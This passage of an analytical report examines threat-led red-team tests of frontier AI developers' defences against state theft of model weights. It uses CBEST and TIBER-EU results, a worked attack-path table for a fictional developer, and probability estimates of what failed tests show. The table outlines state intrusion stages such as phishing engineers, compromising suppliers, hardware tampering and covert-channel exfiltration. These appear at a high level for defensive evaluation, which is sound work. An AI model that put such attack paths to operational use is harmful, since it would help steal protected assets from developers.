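The provider can also state what would make it withdraw the forecast. For example, a forecast that controls on distillation will push a state towards stealing the weights becomes less convincing if attackers switch to a less protected model instead, as Zhipu did. The provider can then revise the forecast before the next test.

### A worked example

Suppose Tarnhill, a fictional AI developer, keeps the weights of an unreleased model in a rented data centre. The adversary is an intelligence service from a large country that wants its own companies to catch up. The threat intelligence provider profiles the country's intelligence services collectively and sets read access to the system that stores the weights as the test's flag.

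The provider grades each stage by the evidence for it. "Seen against AI developers" means a company has reported a suspected state group doing this to a frontier AI developer. "Seen against comparable firms" means the same for a cloud, telecom, chip or other technology company. An "inferred" stage follows from the objective and resembles documented behaviour, but no public case shows it. A "speculative" stage rests only on a judgement about what such an intelligence service could do. The stages use tactic names from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

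| Stage | Evidence | Grade | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: choosing staff to approach | SweetSpecter emailed a few people, apparently all connected with one AI organisation | Seen against AI developers | Threat-led scenario |
| Resource development: preparing AI tools | The 2025 campaign with Claude Code, whose targets included technology companies | Seen against comparable firms | Threat-led scenario |
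| Initial access: phishing an engineer | OpenAI and Proofpoint reports on SweetSpecter; OpenAI blocked the emails | Seen against AI developers | Threat-led scenario |
| Initial access: entering through a cloud supplier | Chinese groups that break into technology companies to reach their customers | Seen against comparable firms | Threat-led scenario |
| Initial access: placing a contractor | North Koreans in remote jobs; Anthropic's admission that its vendors could have hired a threat actor | Seen against comparable firms | Threat-led scenario |
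| Persistence: keeping access for months | Warp Panda at North American technology companies | Seen against comparable firms | Threat-led scenario |
| Credential access: stealing a key that opens other systems | Storm-0558's use of a stolen Microsoft key | Seen against comparable firms | Threat-led scenario |
| Lateral movement: from office systems to the weight store | Midnight Blizzard went from Microsoft's email to source code; no case reaches weights | Inferred | Threat-led scenario, marked as hypothetical |
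| Collection: gathering the weights | Ding collected Google's infrastructure designs, but not weights | Inferred | Threat-led scenario, marked as hypothetical |
| Exfiltration: over ordinary network connections | Spies often remove data this way; no public case involves frontier weights | Inferred | Threat-led scenario, marked as hypothetical |
| Collection: reading weights from the hardware that runs the model | Expert opinion, which varies widely | Speculative | Scenario X only |
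| Exfiltration: through a covert channel | Expert opinion | Speculative | Scenario X only |

Of the 12 rows, two have evidence from AI developers and five from comparable firms. Three are inferences and two are speculation. All the steps near the weights, the asset that justifies the scenario, fall into the weaker grades.

The provider could build two ordinary scenarios from the first ten rows, one starting with a phishing email and the other with a supplier. They would share every step from persistence onwards, so the red team could carry out those steps just once. A placed contractor could provide a third starting point, or a leg-up if the other two failed.

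These scenarios combine evidence about several countries. If Tarnhill's adversary is Chinese, the state example in the contractor row comes from North Korea, and the one in the lateral movement row comes from Russia. Without the Russian case, the lateral movement step would have no close precedent. The provider should name the country in each row, because otherwise "seen against comparable firms" suggests that the same state did everything in the list.

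The full path is also less certain than any one stage. A single route through the first ten rows has eight stages. If each stage had a 90% chance of matching what the service would do, and the chances were independent, the whole path would match only about 43% of the time. At 80% per stage, the figure falls to about 17%. These percentages are invented, but the drop is a good reason to offer the red team alternatives at each stage and to describe the path as one plausible route.

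Exfiltration needs particular care because model weights are large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews with 21 experts, notes that files of several terabytes are harder to remove unnoticed than ideas or algorithms. RAND's recommended defences against leading state services include hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store. If Tarnhill limited the outflow to one gigabyte a day, a state service would need about 1,000 days to take one terabyte by that route. The provider would then have to explain why the service expected to stay hidden for nearly three years, or give it a way round the limit.

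Scenario X could be based on a way round the limit. The service might tamper with a hardware component before it reached the data centre, use it to read the weights while the model was running, and send them out through a covert channel. This path is unsuitable for an ordinary scenario because RAND's experts disagreed particularly strongly about side-channel attacks, which extract information from the physical behaviour of a machine, and the provider has no public case of the whole path being used against an AI developer.

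Scenario X would still need a reason specific to Tarnhill, such as buying equipment from a supplier that the adversary could influence. The control team could simulate the altered component, since installing one in a working data centre would be too risky. If a security company later caught a state service using such a component at a cloud company, the provider could regrade the row and move the step into an ordinary scenario.

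## What would a test built on these scenarios show?

If a red team reaches the system that stores an AI developer's model weights, the developer knows that at least one route was open. The developer learns much less from a failed attempt, because testers work under limits that state attackers do not. The Bank of England acknowledges that real attackers may prepare for months and ignore law and ethics, while testers in its CBEST scheme have about 14 weeks and must respect both.

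The Bank of England therefore asks testers for their opinion as well as their results. At a workshop after the attack, the red team explains how far it got in each scenario and what else it could have achieved with more time and resources. It also goes through the scenarios that were out of scope.

Testers' opinions about what they could have done with more time are hard to check. Those who ran out of time have a reason to claim that another month would have been enough, and their company may benefit from leaving the client worried if it hopes for more work. The control team can learn more by asking the testers what their next step would have been, which defence stood in the way and how many more days they needed. Sometimes it can then let them try, since the Bank wants organisations to consider an extension when the testers have not completed their scenarios.

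An extra month would barely change the difference in scale, though. Three testers working for 14 weeks put in 42 person-weeks. RAND estimates that a standard operation by a leading state service takes 100 people a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, which is more than 120 times as much.

### Which parts of a state operation testers can copy

In CBEST, the testing company needs permission to attack the systems in scope, or it could breach the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking. A state intelligence service can threaten an engineer's relatives, read a supplier's email or tamper with equipment on its way to a data centre. Testers can't do these things, but they can often start the test with the access that those acts would have given them.

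| What a state could do | Lawful substitute | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce or bribe an employee | A volunteer lends an account, or the control team creates one | Whether staff would give in or report the approach |
| Break into a supplier | The supplier agrees to take part, and testers start from its access | Whether the supplier would have noticed |
| Use a flaw that nobody else knows | The control team grants the access that the flaw would give | Whether defenders would spot the real attack |
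| Intercept communications | The organisation hands over what an interceptor could have read | Whether its communications are exposed |
| Alter equipment before delivery | The control team simulates the altered part | Whether checks on delivery would catch it |
| Wait inside a network for years | Testers start with established access | Whether anyone would have noticed in that time |
| Destroy systems | Testers stop at the point where they could begin | Whether the organisation could recover |

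The Bank of England's guide covers simulated insiders, compromised suppliers and attacks that stop before any damage. The other rows apply the same idea more widely.

Most of these substitutes are leg-ups, which let testers skip a stage, so a test that uses one can only show what the attacker could do from that point on. For a top-tier state actor, that is often the more useful thing to know. Few developers could be confident of keeping such an attacker away from every supplier and employee for years, so they need to find out what would stop it once it was inside.

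Time is the hardest thing to simulate. Faisal reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. A 14-week test could not reproduce the whole of an attack in which a state records a developer's traffic today and reads the passwords in it in 2029. The control team could still give the testers some passwords and see what happens.

### What the tests have found

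The most detailed public results are the Bank of England's annual reviews of CBEST. The 2025 review covers 13 tests, while the 2024 review does not give a number. The main weaknesses barely changed from one year to the next.

| Area | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and passwords | Weak passwords or passwords stored in plain text; administrators logging in without a second check; shared privileged accounts | Weak or badly stored passwords; accounts with more access than they need |
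| System maintenance | Unpatched and inconsistently configured systems | The same, plus weak encryption of stored data |
| Networks | "Flat" networks with few internal barriers; development and production systems not kept apart | Poor barriers around critical systems; the same mixing of development and production |
| Staff | Phishing; job descriptions on social media that help attackers | The same, plus helpdesks that did little to check who was calling |
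| Detection and response | Badly tuned monitoring; missed data theft; failure to contain testers after detecting them | Badly tuned monitoring; missed data theft; malicious traffic that passed as legitimate |

For an AI developer, the most worrying finding is missed data theft, which appears in both years. A developer could withstand many other weaknesses if it noticed terabytes of weights leaving its network. The containment problem in the 2024 review is almost as serious, because some defenders saw the intruders and still could not shut them out. Some organisations also lacked suitable communication channels for handling an incident, which could let an intruder read the defenders' plans.

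In 2025, the Bank of England also counted 469 "successful tactics" across the 13 tests, an average of 36 per test. MITRE ATT&CK listed only 14 tactics for company networks at the time, so the Bank must have counted the same tactic several times in one test, perhaps once for each scenario. It published no count of failed attempts, so the figure does not give a success rate.

Neither review reports how many organisations had each weakness or how often the testers reached their flags. The organisations are not a random sample, because the regulators choose most of them. A reader can conclude that these weaknesses are common among large British financial firms, but not that a state service would defeat most of those firms.

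TIBER-EU tests produce the missing numbers, but the results are private. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), each test's summary lists the flags that the red team captured and missed, the attack paths, any blue team detections, the leg-ups and the root causes of successful attacks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) has the testers describe every action they took. According to the *TIBER Short Read*, an introduction by the Dutch and German central banks, organisations may share their findings anonymously within a trusted community once they have fixed the weaknesses. There seems to be no published review of TIBER-EU results comparable to the Bank of England's.

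### Did the choice of adversary matter?

An ordinary penetration test can find problems like weak passwords and unpatched systems. If a team imitating an elite intelligence service reports the same faults as a team imitating a criminal gang, it is reasonable to ask what the ten weeks of intelligence work added.

Elite services also exploit basic faults. In its 2025 review, the NCSC uses Volt Typhoon, which relied on valid accounts, to illustrate the value of basic controls, and reports that dividing a network into separate zones helps block the group's methods. A realistic state scenario can therefore lead to a basic finding, but that finding does not prove the scenario was realistic, because the same fault would have let in almost any other attacker.

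Testers, like real attackers, prefer the easiest route. A red team that finds an administrator's password in a shared spreadsheet has no reason to try anything more sophisticated, even if the profile of the adversary it is imitating includes such methods. The organisation then learns about the spreadsheet but not how well it would resist the methods that distinguish a top-tier state.

The published reviews are a poor measure of what the intelligence contributed, because they report only the most significant findings from all the tests together. Even if every scenario had exposed a fault that only a state would look for, the reviews could easily have omitted those faults. The regulators could use the reports they already hold to compare tests that simulated states with tests that simulated criminals, but with only 13 tests a year, many of them simulating several adversaries, they would need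 several years of data. A better experiment would give two red teams the same target and only one of them the intelligence report, but it would double the cost and risk of the attack, and nobody appears to have published one.

The choice of adversary most likely made little difference to these findings because the organisations still had easy ways in. It did influence where the testers started, for instance with a supplier or an insider instead of an email. The adversary profile matters more as an organisation closes the easy routes, because it determines which harder routes the testers try in the time they have.

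### What a failed attack proves

The value of a realistic scenario is clearest when the red team fails. Suppose that, before the test, a developer's managers think there is a 50% chance that a top-tier state could steal its weights. Suppose also that the red team never succeeds against a developer that is really secure. If the team reaches the weights, the managers should raise their estimate to 100%, however crude the scenario was.

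The meaning of a failed attack depends on the red team's detection rate, which is the chance that it would expose a real weakness if there was one. (It doesn't measure whether the blue team detects the attack.) If 500 of 1,000 developers are vulnerable and the detection rate is 30%, the red team breaks into 150 of the vulnerable developers and fails against the other 350, as well as all 500 secure ones. Of the 850 developers that withstood the attack, 350 are vulnerable, or about 41%. A failed attack therefore lowers the managers' estimate of the chance that their developer is vulnerable from 50% to only 41%.

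| Detection rate | Failed attacks per 1,000 developers | Chance that a state could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 47% |
| 30% | 850 | 41% |
| 50% | 750 | 33% |
| 70% | 650 | 23% |
| 90% | 550 | 9% |

The calculation is the same as for weight thefts that never become public, with the detection rate, *d*, in place of the chance that a theft would become public. In both cases, the lack of a report is good evidence that no attack happened only if an attack would probably have been reported.

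The scenario's realism affects the result through the detection rate, *d*. To expose a weakness, the testers have to try the right route and be skilled enough to exploit what they find there. Suppose the scenarios have a 40% chance of covering the route where the weakness lies, and the team exposes 75% of the weaknesses on the routes it tries. The detection rate is then 30%. With perfect testers and the same scenarios, the rate would rise to 40%, and a failed test attack would leave a 38% chance that a state could succeed. With the same testers and scenarios that covered every route, the rate would rise to 75%, and the chance would fall to 20%. In this example, improving the scenarios helps more than improving the testers.

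Nobody knows these percentages for a top-tier state actor. A control team could estimate its testers' skill by planting a few harmless weaknesses and counting how many they found. It can't check coverage this way, because it would need to know which routes the state would use. In the worked scenario for the fictional developer Tarnhill, all the steps closest to the weights were inferences or speculation, so the provider would have little basis for claiming high coverage. A provider that chose a convenient adversary could lower the detection rate without anyone noticing, and the board would read either way that the testers did not reach the weights.

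Repeating the test adds reassurance slowly. If each test had a 30% detection rate and the tests were independent, a developer would need seven failed attacks to get more reassurance than from one failed attack in a test with a 90% detection rate. At one test every three years, seven tests would span 18 years. The tests would probably not be independent, because each new provider may read its predecessors' reports and make the same assumptions.

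A starting estimate of 50% is also generous to today's developers. Anthropic has conceded that its security is not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attacks. If its managers started at 90%, a failed attack in a test with a 30% detection rate would lower their estimate only to 86%. With a 90% detection rate, the estimate would still be 47%. A developer in that position has little reason to run the test for reassurance, but has good reason to run it to learn which weaknesses to fix first.

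Two details of the test can change how these results should be read. The first is how the attack failed. Defenders who caught the testers and cut them off have shown that they can stop an intruder of that kind. The failure should count for much less if the testers ran out of time unnoticed, because a state service would have carried on.

The second is whether the testers had a leg-up. Suppose they reach the weights after the control team gives them an engineer's account. This proves that the inner defences would fail against someone with such an account, not that a state could get one. If the managers think a state would have an 80% chance of getting the account, they should put its chance of reaching the weights at 80% or more, but not at 100%. The red team's report therefore has to record every leg-up, as the ECB requires in its test summaries.

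### Published tests of AI developers

In 2025 and 2026, no outside tester seems to have published results from an attack test of a frontier developer's defences against weight theft. Several companies and researchers have published related work, but none of it shows what happened when skilled testers tried to reach the weights.

The best-known outside assessment, published in the *Financial Times*, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. According to Mehta, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND never saw its internal systems, and the published accounts do not mention a simulated attack. An assessor can judge from outside whether a company has the right kinds of defence, but only an attack would show whether they work.

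OpenAI announced in March 2025 that the security company SpecterOps was running simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. This is the closest thing to a public example of a threat-led test of a frontier developer. The announcement did not name an adversary or give any results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers imitated a state or tried to reach the model weights.

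Anthropic has written more about its defences. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures it adopted that May, partly to protect model weights from theft. The company set this standard itself, mainly with non-state attackers in mind, and the report is its own account of how it met the standard. Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Those reviewers would examine documents, which may reveal a claim with no evidence behind it but not an unguarded server.

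*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more thorough check, in which outside auditors get deep, secure access to confidential information and verify developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. At the higher levels, an auditor could check a developer's account of its own attack tests, including the parts the developer could not safely publish.

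Developers have good reasons to keep the details private, since a full report would show a state service where to look. But they could publish some facts without much risk: the level of attacker simulated, the number of testers, the number of weeks, the leg-ups the testers received, whether they reached the weights and whether the defenders noticed. Without these facts, readers told that outside testers failed to steal a model can't tell whether the detection rate is 10% or 90%.
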